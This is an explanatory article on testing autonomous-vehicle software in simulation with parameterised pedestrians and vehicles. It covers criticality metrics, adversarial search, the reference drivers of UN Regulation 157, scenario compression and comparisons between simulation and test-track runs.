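# Testing autonomous vehicles with parameterised road users, from one pedestrian to crowded traffic

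## How a test with parameterised road users works, and why it grows so fast

Scenario-based testing checks an autonomous vehicle's software in simulated traffic. This software, called the driving stack, perceives the surroundings, predicts how others will move, plans a path and controls the vehicle, which is called the ego vehicle. Every pedestrian, cyclist or other vehicle in the scene is a simulated road user, which software papers often call an NPC (non-player character). Developers give the simulated road users adjustable behaviour, such as how fast they walk or when they brake, and search for settings at which the driving stack fails. Failure usually means a collision.

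Developers rely on simulation because dangerous situations occur too rarely on real roads. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, say that validating an autonomous vehicle at the level of human drivers would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving, and sometimes hundreds of billions. A simulator can produce a near miss on demand, but someone has to choose which situations to simulate. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, reviewed 86 papers on that choice and call the number of possible scenarios "virtually infinite".

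### One test from start to finish

In an example test, an ego vehicle drives along a straight street at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) while one pedestrian stands on the kerb. The tester varies three parameters: when the pedestrian starts to cross (0 to 4 seconds into the run), how fast they walk (0.5 to 2.5 metres per second) and where they cross (40 to 80 metres down the street). The parameter space is the set of all combinations of values within these ranges. Each point in that space is a concrete scenario, with every value fixed so that it can be run.

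In the first run, the pedestrian starts at 1 second, walks at 1.25 metres per second and has a crossing point at 60 metres. The ego vehicle will sweep a strip of road 2 metres wide that begins 2.5 metres from the kerb. The pedestrian reaches this strip at 3.0 seconds and leaves it at 4.6 seconds. The ego vehicle arrives at 6.0 seconds, so there is no collision and the gap is 1.4 seconds. This gap is a criticality measure, a number that expresses how close a run came to a collision.

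The search program uses that number to choose the next test. It moves the start to 2 seconds, which shrinks the gap to 0.4 seconds if the ego vehicle holds its speed. A smaller gap is closer to a collision, so the program continues in the same direction and tries 2.5 seconds. Now the pedestrian occupies the strip from 4.5 to 6.1 seconds, and an ego vehicle that does not slow down hits them at 6.0 seconds. Whether there is a collision depends on whether the driving stack detects the pedestrian, expects them to keep walking and brakes in time, so the tester has to run it to find out. Choosing each test from the results of earlier ones in order to cause a failure is called adversarial search.

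*Fitness Functions for Testing Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems* (Hauer, Pretschner and Holzmüller, 2019) describes the general loop. It starts from a set of scenarios that an expert wrote or a program drew at random. The simulator runs them, a formula scores them, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the parameter values to try to improve the scores. The loop ends when the scores stop improving or the computing time runs out. The optimiser uses only the parameters and the scores, not the internals of the driving stack, so the method also works on software built from large neural networks.

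### Time-to-collision and post-encroachment time

The gaps of 1.4 and 0.4 seconds are post-encroachment times. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2021) defines this measure as the time from when the first party leaves a conflict area, a patch of road that both parties pass through, to when the second party enters it. For the start at 2 seconds, that is 6.0 − 5.6 = 0.4 seconds. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) applies the measure to intersections, roundabouts and encounters with vulnerable road users such as pedestrians, and assigns the value 0 to a collision.

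*Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces time-to-collision to Hayward in 1972 and calls it the most used measure. Time-to-collision is the number of seconds until two parties touch, calculated from a single instant by assuming that both keep moving as a simple model predicts, usually at constant velocity. An ego vehicle travelling at 15 metres per second, 20 metres behind a car travelling at 10, closes the distance at 5 metres per second, so the time-to-collision is 20 / 5 = 4 seconds. If the model predicts no contact, the value is infinite.

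Time-to-collision therefore works well when one car follows another, but poorly when paths cross. In the run with the 0.4-second gap, it is infinite throughout, because at every instant the forecast shows the pedestrian leaving the strip just before the ego vehicle reaches it. Westhofen and colleagues make the same criticism of the measure at intersections, where two paths may cross but simple forecasts rarely put both vehicles in the same spot at the same moment.

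Post-encroachment time can also miss a near-collision. If the ego vehicle brakes as hard as it can, stops half a metre from the pedestrian and waits, the pedestrian is long gone when it drives on, so the run scores several seconds and looks safe. Testers therefore combine measures. The 2026 assessment also uses the smallest clearance ahead of the vehicle, the time it took to start braking and a time-to-collision measure.

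A search usually needs one number for the whole run. A common choice is the smallest time-to-collision between the ego vehicle and any other road user at any point in the run. Westhofen and colleagues doubt that any one way of aggregating over time is best in general. Distance is a simpler measure, but Hauer and colleagues point out that 5 metres is ample at very low speed and far too little on a motorway. They subtract the safe distance at the current speeds from the actual distance and score a run by the smallest result, which is negative if the ego vehicle broke its safety distance.

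### What the tester varies

The pedestrian on the street is defined by a few numbers fixed at the start. So are the vehicles in a motorway example from Hauer and colleagues, where the ego vehicle should move into the middle lane just as another car does. Three other cars each have a starting position (0 to 300 metres), a starting time (0 to 3 seconds) and a target speed (80 to 140 km/h), and one of them also has a time for its lane change (6 to 13 seconds), which makes ten parameters. Such a scenario is easy to read and repeat. But most combinations of values are useless as tests, because the ego vehicle never changes lane or the other car changes lane several seconds too late to matter. Hauer and colleagues therefore score these scenarios too, and the score improves as a scenario gets closer to the intended positions and timing. However the scenarios are scored, the road users still follow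 a script, so a pedestrian who would stop on seeing a car in real life walks into it.

A tester can instead let the search pick an action at every time step, for instance a new acceleration for the pedestrian. The pedestrian can then hesitate, turn back or lunge. Most of the methods in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) work on sequences of this kind. The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the length of the run. With five possible accelerations and 20 time steps, a single pedestrian has 5²⁰ possible sequences, about 95 trillion. Some methods avoid searching complete sequences one by one by using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error a rule for choosing the next action based on the current situation.

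The remaining option is to vary the settings of a behaviour model, a rule or learned policy that turns parameters and surroundings into movement. A simple one might have the pedestrian wait until the next car is at least *g* seconds away, then cross at speed *w*, and hurry if the car comes close. The tester varies only *g* and *w*, so the parameter space stays the same size however long the run lasts. The simulation is then a closed loop, in which the ego vehicle and the other road users react to each other. An ego vehicle that slows early, for example, may lead the pedestrian to cross. The value of the results depends on how realistic the model is. A collision at *g* = 0.5 matters only if some people do step out when the next car is half a second away.

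### Any failure, the likeliest failure, or the failure rate

Two teams that search the same street with the same pedestrian can have different aims, and Corso and colleagues distinguish three. Here *x* is a concrete scenario (or a sequence of actions), and *p(x)* is its probability under the base distribution, which describes ordinary traffic.

*Falsification* searches for any *x* at which the driving stack fails. An optimiser lowers the criticality measure until a run fails, and then it can stop. The search needs ranges for the parameters but not probabilities. According to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), such searches tend to converge on one failure and leave the rest of the space unexplored. The failure they find may also involve a pedestrian who would never appear in real traffic.

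*Most-likely failure analysis* looks for the failing *x* with the largest *p(x)*. The search cannot stop at the first collision, because a more probable one may exist. Corso and colleagues score a safe run higher the closer it came to failure, and a failing run higher the more probable it is. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020) describes adaptive stress testing, an earlier method that uses reinforcement learning to search for the most likely failure.

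*Failure probability estimation* means estimating what share of runs would fail if *x* came from the base distribution. An optimiser alone can't do this, because it concentrates its tests in the most dangerous part of the space, and the share that fail there doesn't indicate the share that would fail on the road. Drawing scenarios directly from *p* gives a valid estimate but is slow. If one run in a million fails, it takes about 100 million runs, or 95 years of simulation at 30 seconds a run, to see the 100 failures needed for an estimate good to roughly 10%. Importance sampling reduces this time by drawing dangerous cases more often than they occur and weighting the results to correct the estimate.

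Falsification, finding the most likely failure and estimating the failure rate can give very different answers. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the driving stack hits pedestrians in two situations: when someone sprints into the road, which happens once in a million crossings, and when someone steps out from behind a parked van, which happens once in ten thousand. Falsification may return either. The van case is the most likely failure, and it accounts for 100 of the 101 failures per million crossings, so fixing it removes most of the problem. But if the stack fails for a thousand different odd behaviours, each occurring once in a million crossings, fixing the most likely failure removes only a thousandth of the total.

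*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues for estimating the failure probability directly, since a method that does so must find failures along the way and can then identify the most likely one. This is reasonable, but it makes the estimate depend heavily on *p*. Liu and Feng put the probability of safety-critical behaviour at around one in a million, so even a tiny absolute error in the behaviour model can be larger than the probability being estimated.

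### The growth in numbers

The simplest way to cover a parameter space is a grid. If each road user has three parameters and each parameter takes five values, one road user gives 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 concrete scenarios. Each additional road user multiplies the total by 125, because each of its variants can occur with every combination of the others' variants. The times in the table assume 30 seconds per run, one run after another.

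| Simulated road users | Parameters | Concrete scenarios | Simulation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 125 | about 1 hour |
| 2 | 6 | 15,625 | about 5 days |
| 3 | 9 | about 2 million | nearly 2 years |
| 4 | 12 | about 244 million | some 230 years |
| 10 | 30 | about 9 × 10²⁰ | about 9 × 10¹⁴ years |

Even with a thousand simulators running in parallel, the grid for four road users would take about 85 days, and a fifth road user would raise that to 29 years. Five values per parameter is also coarse. If the pedestrian's start time ranges over 4 seconds, the grid tests it only once per second and can miss a fault that appears only within a particular quarter of a second. Using ten values per parameter would raise the number of tests from 244 million to a trillion.

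The mathematician Richard Bellman named this the curse of dimensionality. Liu and Feng state it for a function of *d* variables when all we know is that its rate of change stays below some fixed limit. Estimating the function to within an error ε on a grid then takes on the order of (1/ε)^*d* evaluations. Each new road user adds parameters, which increases the exponent *d*. Liu and Feng distinguish this from what they call the curse of rarity, which is that nearly all runs contain no dangerous event to learn from.

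The full grid is a worst case. An adversarial search uses the scores to choose its next runs and with luck finds a failure within a few hundred, but unlike the grid, it may leave parts of the space untested. Many road users also have no influence on the ego vehicle. In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) had people watch 20-second clips of recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, published by the driverless-car company, and mark everyone whose presence affected the recording vehicle. Five people labelled each clip, and a road user counted if at least one of them marked it. Even by this generous standard, only 13% of the road users in a scene counted on average, and in 93% of scenes fewer than 30% did.

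In a scene with 30 road users, 13% is about four, which still leaves 244 million scenarios. The 13% may also be too low. The labellers did not have to trace chains of influence, so in a queue of five cars they marked only the one directly in front, although the effect of the first car's braking can travel down the whole line. The labels describe what people did that day, but a search changes what they do, and a bystander on the pavement becomes relevant as soon as a parameter sends them into the road. Software may also respond to road users whom a human driver would ignore. When Roelofs and colleagues deleted the road users labelled irrelevant from the recordings, the error of the trajectory-prediction models they tested, which are one part of a driving stack, changed by 25 to 38% of its original size.

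Another way to shrink the problem is to split it into smaller ones. The Stanford AI Lab describes a method that pairs each road user with the ego vehicle, solves each two-party problem separately, then combines the solutions and refines them in simulations of the full scene. On the grid, four pairs take 4 × 125 = 500 runs instead of 244 million. The full-scene simulations are included because, as Corso and colleagues caution, a simple way of combining the pairs may miss what road users cause jointly. In the parked van example, the collision happens only when both the van and the pedestrian are present. With only the van on the street, the ego vehicle drives past, and with only the pedestrian, it sees them in good time and brakes.

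## A few parameters set by law: the lane-keeping scenarios of UN Regulation 157

Because road users can combine in so many ways, a regulator has to pick a few situations that every vehicle must handle. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets these situations for automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake on a motorway without further input from the driver. The regulation came into force in January 2021, and the UN treaty record lists 57 parties.

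The original version limited these systems to 60 km/h. The limit is now 130 km/h, but only for systems that can change lanes on their own to reach a safe stopping place when the driver does not respond. All these systems may operate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The basic safety rule is that the system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable".

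An annex gives guidance on which collisions count as preventable in three scenarios. In a cut-in, another vehicle suddenly moves into the ego vehicle's lane just ahead of it. In a cut-out, the vehicle in front suddenly leaves the lane and exposes a stationary one. In the third, the vehicle in front brakes hard. Only the cut-out involves two other vehicles.

The regulation has a short clause on pedestrians, although they are banned from the roads it covers. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the system must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at no more than 5 km/h, if the expected point of impact is within 0.2 metres of the car's centreline. Above 60 km/h, it only has to have strategies that reduce the potential for a collision. The clause does not cover a pedestrian who steps out from behind something, or two pedestrians at once.

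Other rules cover vehicles that will routinely meet pedestrians. The European Union has rules for fully automated vehicles that carry passengers or goods within a predefined area or along a fixed route, and for automated valet parking. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Regulation 157 uses a similar standard and expresses it as a computer model of a competent and careful driver.

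### Which collisions a careful driver would avoid

Four numbers define a simple cut-in: the ego vehicle's speed, the other car's speed, the other car's sideways speed and the initial gap between them. The other car keeps its forward speed and drifts sideways at a constant rate until it has changed lanes. A grid with five values for each number has 625 concrete scenarios, which take about five hours to simulate.

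The reference driver in the regulation's first model can only brake. A car normally wanders up to 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane, so the driver notices nothing until the other car has drifted further than that. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk, and the situation counts as dangerous if the time-to-collision is below 2 seconds. Another 0.75 seconds pass before the car starts to slow. The braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or 7.6 metres per second squared.

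Suppose the ego vehicle travels at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and the other car at 20, so the gap closes at 10 metres per second. The other car drifts sideways at 0.75 metres per second. The table shows the reference driver in two versions of this cut-in, with starting gaps of 28 and 25 metres.

| Time | Event | Gap, first version | Gap, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The other car starts to drift | 28 m | 25 m |
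| 0.5 s | It is 0.375 m off centre | 23 m | 20 m |
| 0.9 s | The driver has judged the risk | 19 m | 16 m |
| 1.65 s | Braking begins | 11.5 m | 8.5 m |
| 2.25 s | Braking reaches full strength | 6.0 m | 3.0 m |
| Outcome | | Speeds match with 2.0 m left | Collision at about 14 km/h |

If the driving stack hits the other car in the first version, it fails, because the reference driver would have avoided the collision. In the second version, the collision counts as unpreventable. According to the United Nations text, an automated system may well avoid some collisions that a human could not.

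The main body of the regulation has a simpler test for cut-ins by slower vehicles that hold their speed. It applies when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 metres past the lane marking, provided its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. The system must avoid a collision if the time-to-collision at that moment is greater than

v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where *v* is the closing speed in metres per second. This is the time that a vehicle needs if it reacts after 0.35 seconds and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. At a closing speed of 10, the threshold is 1.18 seconds. If the other car is 1.9 metres wide and starts in the centre of a 3.5-metre lane, it reaches the 0.3-metre point after 1.47 seconds. The time-to-collision is then 1.33 seconds in the first version and 1.03 in the second, so the formula and the reference driver agree on both.

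### What the fixed parameters leave out

Real drivers vary their speed while changing lanes, and they brake unevenly. According to *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2024), the regulation's parameters assume constant speed and even braking without a stated reason, and many research papers choose their parameters in the same way.

To test whether a few parameters can stand in for recorded movement, the researchers took 362 cut-ins, 819 cut-outs and 482 cases of a braking lead vehicle from highD, a collection of drone recordings of German motorways. The recordings contain no collisions or near-collisions, so they ran each manoeuvre with the ego vehicle at ten following distances, from 2 seconds down to 0.2 seconds. They simulated every run twice, once with the other vehicle's recorded movement and once with a version rebuilt from the parameters,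 and compared the results. They did this with four driver models controlling the ego vehicle. A run counted as a failure if it ended in a collision or if either of two measures showed that it came too close to one.

For the braking lead vehicle, parameters like those in the regulation did badly on most of the comparisons. They describe the manoeuvre by its initial speed, final speed and mean deceleration, so steady braking can have the same values as gentle braking followed by hard braking. Scenarios rebuilt from these parameters missed many failures that occurred with the recorded movement. For cut-ins, adding the other car's mean acceleration brought the results closer to those from the recorded movement. Treating the lane change as instantaneous usually made the agreement worse, because the ego vehicle had less time to react and failed in runs that it passed with the recorded movement.

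The choice of driver model also made a large difference. In 4,820 runs with a braking lead vehicle, the competent and careful driver collided 1,303 times. The fuzzy safety model, the regulation's alternative reference driver, begins gentle braking earlier and collided 15 times. A manufacturer could therefore excuse far more collisions by choosing the competent and careful driver. Part of this gap may come from how de Gelder and Op den Camp programmed that model. Their version ignores the lead vehicle's deceleration and waits for a low time-to-collision, whereas under the regulation, deceleration and following distance alert the driver in this scenario.

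They recommend that future amendments require the choice of parameters to be justified, taking account of the system, the type of scenario and the measure of failure. This seems a modest request, since an unsafe vehicle can be approved if the test misses its failures.

### Reducing 53 numbers to four

De Gelder, Hof and colleagues (2022) point out in *Scenario Parameter Generation Method and Scenario Representativeness Metric* that too few parameters leave out real variations, while too many make it impossible to estimate how probable each combination is. Those probabilities are needed to calculate a failure rate, and a few hundred recordings provide very little information about how dozens of parameters vary together.

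They solve this by measuring a manoeuvre in detail and then compressing the measurements. They recorded 63 hours of driving by 20 people and extracted 1,150 cases in which the lead vehicle braked. They describe each case with 53 numbers: the lead vehicle's acceleration at 50 evenly spaced moments, the duration, the initial speed and the initial time gap. They then scale the numbers so that the 50 accelerations together carry as much weight as any one of the other three.

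The compression uses singular value decomposition, a standard technique from linear algebra. The scaled measurements go into a matrix *X* with one column per recorded case, after subtraction of the average case. The decomposition writes this matrix as

X = U Σ Vᵀ.

Each column of *U* is a pattern, a typical way in which all 53 numbers depart from the average together. The diagonal of Σ holds the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, which rank the patterns by how much of the variation they explain. *V* holds the amount of each pattern in each case. Keeping only the first *d* patterns gives an approximation of case *i*,

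xᵢ ≈ μ + σ₁vᵢ₁u₁ + … + σ_d vᵢ_d u_d,

where μ is the average case and *uⱼ* is the *j*-th pattern. The *d* coefficients σⱼvᵢⱼ replace the 53 measurements.

One of the hard-braking cases has the coefficients −0.28, 0.75, −0.46 and 1.56. The average time gap is 1.49 seconds, and one unit of each of the four patterns changes it by 0.28, −0.06, 0.29 and −0.08 seconds, respectively. Multiplying each coefficient by its pattern's change and adding the results to the average gives 1.49 − 0.08 − 0.05 − 0.13 − 0.12 = 1.11 seconds, close to the measured 1.08. The same four coefficients reproduce the duration, the initial speed and the whole acceleration curve, although the reproduced curve is smoother than the original.

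The share of the variation that *d* patterns explain is the sum of their squared singular values divided by the sum of all the squared singular values. Four patterns explain 90.4% of the variation for the braking lead vehicle. For cut-ins, each initially described by 103 numbers, three patterns explain 84.5%.

To generate a new scenario, the method picks a recorded case at random, shifts its coefficients slightly and converts them back into a full manoeuvre. De Gelder and colleagues compared the generated scenarios with held-back recordings, using a distance that also penalises copying the original data. The best score for the braking lead vehicle was 0.84 with four patterns, where lower is better. Using four conventional parameters and assuming that the speed follows a fixed curve gave scores between 2.31 and 4.76. The advantage was smaller for cut-ins, at 1.30 against about 1.7.

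However, a good match to traffic in general does not guarantee the right test results. Three patterns scored best on this distance for cut-ins, but when de Gelder and Op den Camp later compared simulation outcomes, four or five usually did best. For cut-outs, even five were too few for two of the four driver models. The coefficients are also harder to use in a regulation than speeds and distances, because a coefficient of 0.75 on the second pattern means nothing to a driver or an inspector.

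The method is also unlikely to generate an emergency stop if the recordings contain none. The other vehicle's path is fixed before the run starts, so it cannot react to the ego vehicle. De Gelder and colleagues suggest compressing the settings of a behaviour model in such cases. They leave scenarios with several moving road users to future work.

### Searching for collisions that the software should have avoided

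Testers can also use the reference driver to judge collisions from an adversarial search. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents CARS, a system that makes one vehicle at a time drive into conflict with the ego vehicle. A collision counts as the ego vehicle's responsibility if a reference driver in its place would have avoided it.

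CARS first chooses the adversary. Ten times a second, it computes 13 features of every surrounding vehicle, including its distance, relative speed and time-to-collision. A classifier converts these into a score for how likely the vehicle is to become a threat. The highest-scoring vehicle becomes the adversary, but another vehicle replaces it only after scoring highest for five steps in a row, so a momentary change in the traffic does not cause a switch. In validation scenes with a labelled adversary, the classifier ranked that vehicle first 83% of the time and among the top three 97.8% of the time. The adversary changed during 12 to 16% of runs.

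A diffusion model then drives the chosen vehicle. Such a model learns to turn random noise into realistic data by removing the noise in small steps. Here it generates two seconds of accelerations and turning rates, based on the map and the recent movements of the ego vehicle and its neighbours. It first learns ordinary driving from nuScenes, a set of recordings from Boston and Singapore. Its output is a mixture of eight bell curves, so it can represent distinct options, such as staying in lane or merging, that a single bell curve would tend to blend.

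Reinforcement learning then turns this driver into an aggressive adversary. The adversary earns reward for approaching the ego vehicle from ahead or behind, for getting close to it sideways and for hitting it, and loses reward as time passes. Xiao and colleagues say the training aims for collisions that are the ego vehicle's responsibility, but the reward has no term for whether a collision was avoidable. They check that afterwards by replaying the run with the fuzzy safety model controlling the ego vehicle's braking. The adversary repeats its movement exactly, and the ego vehicle follows its original path.

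CARS produced 408 collisions on nuScenes, and the fuzzy safety model avoided 362 of them, or 88.7%. A Japanese version of the careful driver avoided 79.7%, and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules for safe distances, avoided 97.1%. All three avoided the same 73.8% of the collisions, and only 2.2% were avoided by none of them.

Xiao and colleagues applied the same check to three other methods. SafeSim also uses a diffusion model, and Bezier-CAT steers a vehicle along an interception curve. STRIVE alters every vehicle in a scene and has its own check that a collision is avoidable. The last column of the table gives the average share of time steps in which the adversary broke a limit on acceleration, sideways acceleration or how abruptly acceleration changed.

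| Method | Collisions that the fuzzy safety model avoided | Time steps with implausible movement |
|---|---|---|
| CARS | 88.7% | 0.04% |
| CARS with a single bell curve | 45.2% | 27.40% |
| SafeSim | 44.8% | 12.94% |
| Bezier-CAT | 21.1% | 73.08% |
| STRIVE | 7.3% | 36.39% |

The differences are large, but SafeSim's percentage is based on only about 29 collisions. The software under test was a research planner, not a full driving stack. In 129 of the 362 avoidable collisions, the reference driver needed only comfortable braking to avoid the crash, which suggests that the planner was not a strong one. With two other planners, the share was still 86 to 88%, so the result at least does not depend on one planner's weakness.

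The reference driver in the replay cannot steer, so some collisions that it fails to avoid may still have been avoidable. The replay may also make some collisions look avoidable when they were not, because the adversary only repeats its recorded movement. In the original run, the adversary could respond to the ego vehicle, so if the ego vehicle had braked earlier, the adversary might have changed course and hit it anyway.

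Braking is also a worse standard where paths curve or cross. Without retraining, CARS reached 76.4% on Chinese motorways but only 57.5% at a German roundabout. The adversary is always a single vehicle, so the method cannot find failures that occur only when two road users act together. Xiao and colleagues note that pedestrians and cyclists would need their own limits on plausible movement and their own rules of responsibility.

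## From simulation to a test track: one pedestrian with a few parameters

All the CARS collisions happened in a simulator, which only approximates a real car on a real road. A real car might have avoided some of them, or crashed where the simulated one did not. Fremont and colleagues (2020) studied this problem with a single pedestrian in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. They built a digital twin (a detailed virtual copy) of GoMentum Station, a test track in Concord, California. They could then run a scenario in the simulator and stage it on the track with a real car and a pedestrian dummy.

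In this early work, the car was a Lincoln MKZ running an old version of Apollo, the open-source driving stack from the Chinese company Baidu. Baidu has since replaced that version, so we can learn little about current software from the particular failures, though the method is less dated.

### A scenario written as a program

The team described the scenario in Scenic, a programming language for test scenarios. A variable in a Scenic program can have a range or a probability distribution instead of a single value. One program therefore describes a family of scenarios, and each time it runs, it generates one concrete scenario from that family. For the pedestrian on the kerb, a tester would enter 0 to 4 seconds as the start time and 0.5 to 2.5 metres per second as the walking speed.

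The tester can also add conditions, for instance that the pedestrian must start near an intersection. Every scene the program samples must satisfy these conditions (*Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation*, 2021). Scenic also reads standard road maps, so the tester can place objects relative to the road and to each other without working out coordinates.

Fremont and colleagues used a pedestrian who hesitates while crossing, and varied when the pedestrian sets off, how far the pedestrian walks before hesitating and how long the hesitation lasts. The tester enters a range for each, such as 1 to 3 seconds for the hesitation. Scenic treats every value in a range as equally likely, regardless of how real pedestrians behave, so these ranges are not a base distribution.

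Researchers still use Scenic. *ScenicRules* (2026) builds a driving benchmark with it and connects it to the simulators CARLA and MetaDrive. *VAST* (2026) connects Scenic to Autoware, another open-source driving stack. It uses Scenic instead of the industry standard, OpenSCENARIO, because probability distributions are a core part of Scenic.

### A score from a formal requirement

A second tool, VerifAI, runs the search and checks each run against a safety requirement. *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) presents it as a toolkit for analysing systems that contain machine learning.

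The team wrote its requirements in metric temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how quantities change over time. Suppose the requirement is that the distance *d* between the car and the pedestrian always stays above 2 metres. The score of a run is then

ρ = min over all times *t* of (d(t) − 2).

If the car comes no closer than 2.8 metres, the score is 0.8 and the run passes. If its closest distance is 1.5 metres, the score is −0.5 and the run fails. This resembles the score that Hauer and colleagues get by subtracting the safe distance from the actual one, but the logic can also express deadlines. A tester could require that whenever the pedestrian is less than 10 metres away, the car slows to below 3 metres per second within 2 seconds. For "whenever", the logic takes the lowest score over the run, and for "within 2 seconds" it takes the highest score in that window. If the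 pedestrian is 6 metres away and the car slows only to 3.5 metres per second in the next 2 seconds, the score at that moment is −0.5.

A run that has to meet both requirements gets the lower of the two scores. One score is in metres and the other in metres per second, so the tester has to scale them so that neither requirement dominates the search.

Simulating a pedestrian with only three parameters takes little compute. Track time is the bottleneck, because every run needs the car, the dummy and a crew to reset them. The simulator is therefore used to find the few cases worth staging on the track.

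### Safe and unsafe cases on the track

Fremont and colleagues tested both safe and unsafe simulated cases on the track, since a simulator can be wrong in two ways. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) calls these false alarms, which are simulated failures that do not recur in reality, and false confidence, which arises when a simulator misses real failures. Testing only the unsafe cases on the track would reveal false alarms but not the failures the simulator missed.

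Nearly all the cases that were safe in simulation were also safe on the track. More than half of the unsafe cases were also unsafe on the track, but a sizeable minority were not. These results suggest that simulation can pick out useful track tests, but there were too few runs to tell precisely how often simulation is wrong.

Even a small rate of false confidence can matter more than a large rate of false alarms, because most scenarios are safe in simulation. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 scenarios fail in simulation, and 12 of those also fail in reality. If 5% of the 980 scenarios that were safe in simulation fail in reality, that adds 49 real failures. The simulator would then have found only 12 of 61 real failures, although 95% of its safe results were correct.

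### Why the results differ

The clearest evidence on the causes comes from tests of a much smaller car. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) drove it around indoor tracks with stationary obstacles and repeated the tests in a digital twin. They also combined real and simulated testing in two ways. In one, the real car drove while its software received only simulated sensor data. In the other, called mixed reality, they inserted virtual objects into the data from the car's real sensors.

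They tested two driving systems. One was a neural network that turned camera images directly into driving commands, and the other detected obstacles with a depth sensor and then planned a path. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane. Neither system failed on the easy course in any of the four set-ups. The table shows the failures elsewhere.

| System and course | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality | Reality |
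|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, hard course | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Depth sensor, hard course | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Depth sensor, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Simulation produced false alarms in the first row and false confidence in the next two. Sensing explains most of these errors. On the hard course, the camera network failed with simulated images even when a real car carried out its commands, so the simulated car's movement can't have been the only problem. Lambertenghi and colleagues also repeated the hard course with the depth-sensor system, but gave its planner the obstacles' exact positions. All eight real runs and all eight simulated runs then succeeded.

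Vehicle dynamics also differed. Given the same steering commands, the simulated car's left-turn radius was 0.81 metres smaller than the real car's 1.79 metres. The error for right turns was only 0.16 metres, and Lambertenghi and colleagues suspect that the digital twin had been calibrated on right turns. Tests with a full-size car can expose similar faults. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) compared simulated and real stunt driving and found that the car rotated the same way in both. But the errors in sideways acceleration and body roll were inconsistent with each other, because more sideways acceleration produces more body roll in a physical vehicle.

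The obstacles on the indoor tracks did not move, so the experiment could not test timing, which matters much more with a pedestrian. In the street example, the pedestrian who starts at 2 seconds leaves the ego vehicle's path 0.4 seconds before it arrives. A dummy would still be in the path if it started half a second late, or if it started on time but the car was 5 metres further along than planned. A track run can therefore have a different outcome from its simulation even if the sensors and brakes behave identically.

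The dummy may also look different to a sensor from both a real pedestrian and the simulated one, and it follows its programmed movement where a person might jump back. One alternative is to put a human in the loop. *Evaluating Interactions between Automated Vehicles and Cyclists* (2025) connects a real automated shuttle bus to a person on a stationary bicycle through a virtual street, so that each can react to the other without danger. Its validation compares the shuttle's path in this setup with its path on a proving ground, but doesn't examine whether failures recur.

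Mixed reality matched the real failure counts in every row of the table, but each row contains only three to eight runs. Four failures in eight runs are compatible with a true failure rate between about 16% and 84%, at 95% confidence. A larger experiment with a physical robot also found that simulation can give false confidence. In *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026), simulation caught 67% of the disturbances that made the robot fail and missed the other 28.

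### Track tests since 2020

In 2025 and 2026, nobody seems to have published a repeat of the 2020 comparison with a full-size car, a moving pedestrian dummy and matched safe and unsafe cases. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality. Of these, 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions, and only eight reported how often the system passed or a human had to take over.

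The closest recent test also started from Scenic. In *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025) used a language model to devise dangerous situations and turn them into Scenic programs. They then staged two situations on a closed road, 15 times each. The car reacted too late in 11 of the runs where a pedestrian emerged from behind an obstruction, and failed to change its path in nine of the runs where a scooter accelerated towards it during a left turn. It failed this often even though the team had made the tests easier, for example by limiting the car's speed.

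The track test shows that the scenarios can cause problems for a real car, but it is not, as Liu and colleagues claim, definitive evidence that they identify physical risks and not just simulator artefacts. The road layout was only similar to the simulated one, and the team did not name the vehicle or report how its software did in simulation. They also staged no scenarios that had been safe in simulation, so the test can't show whether such scenarios are safe for a real car.

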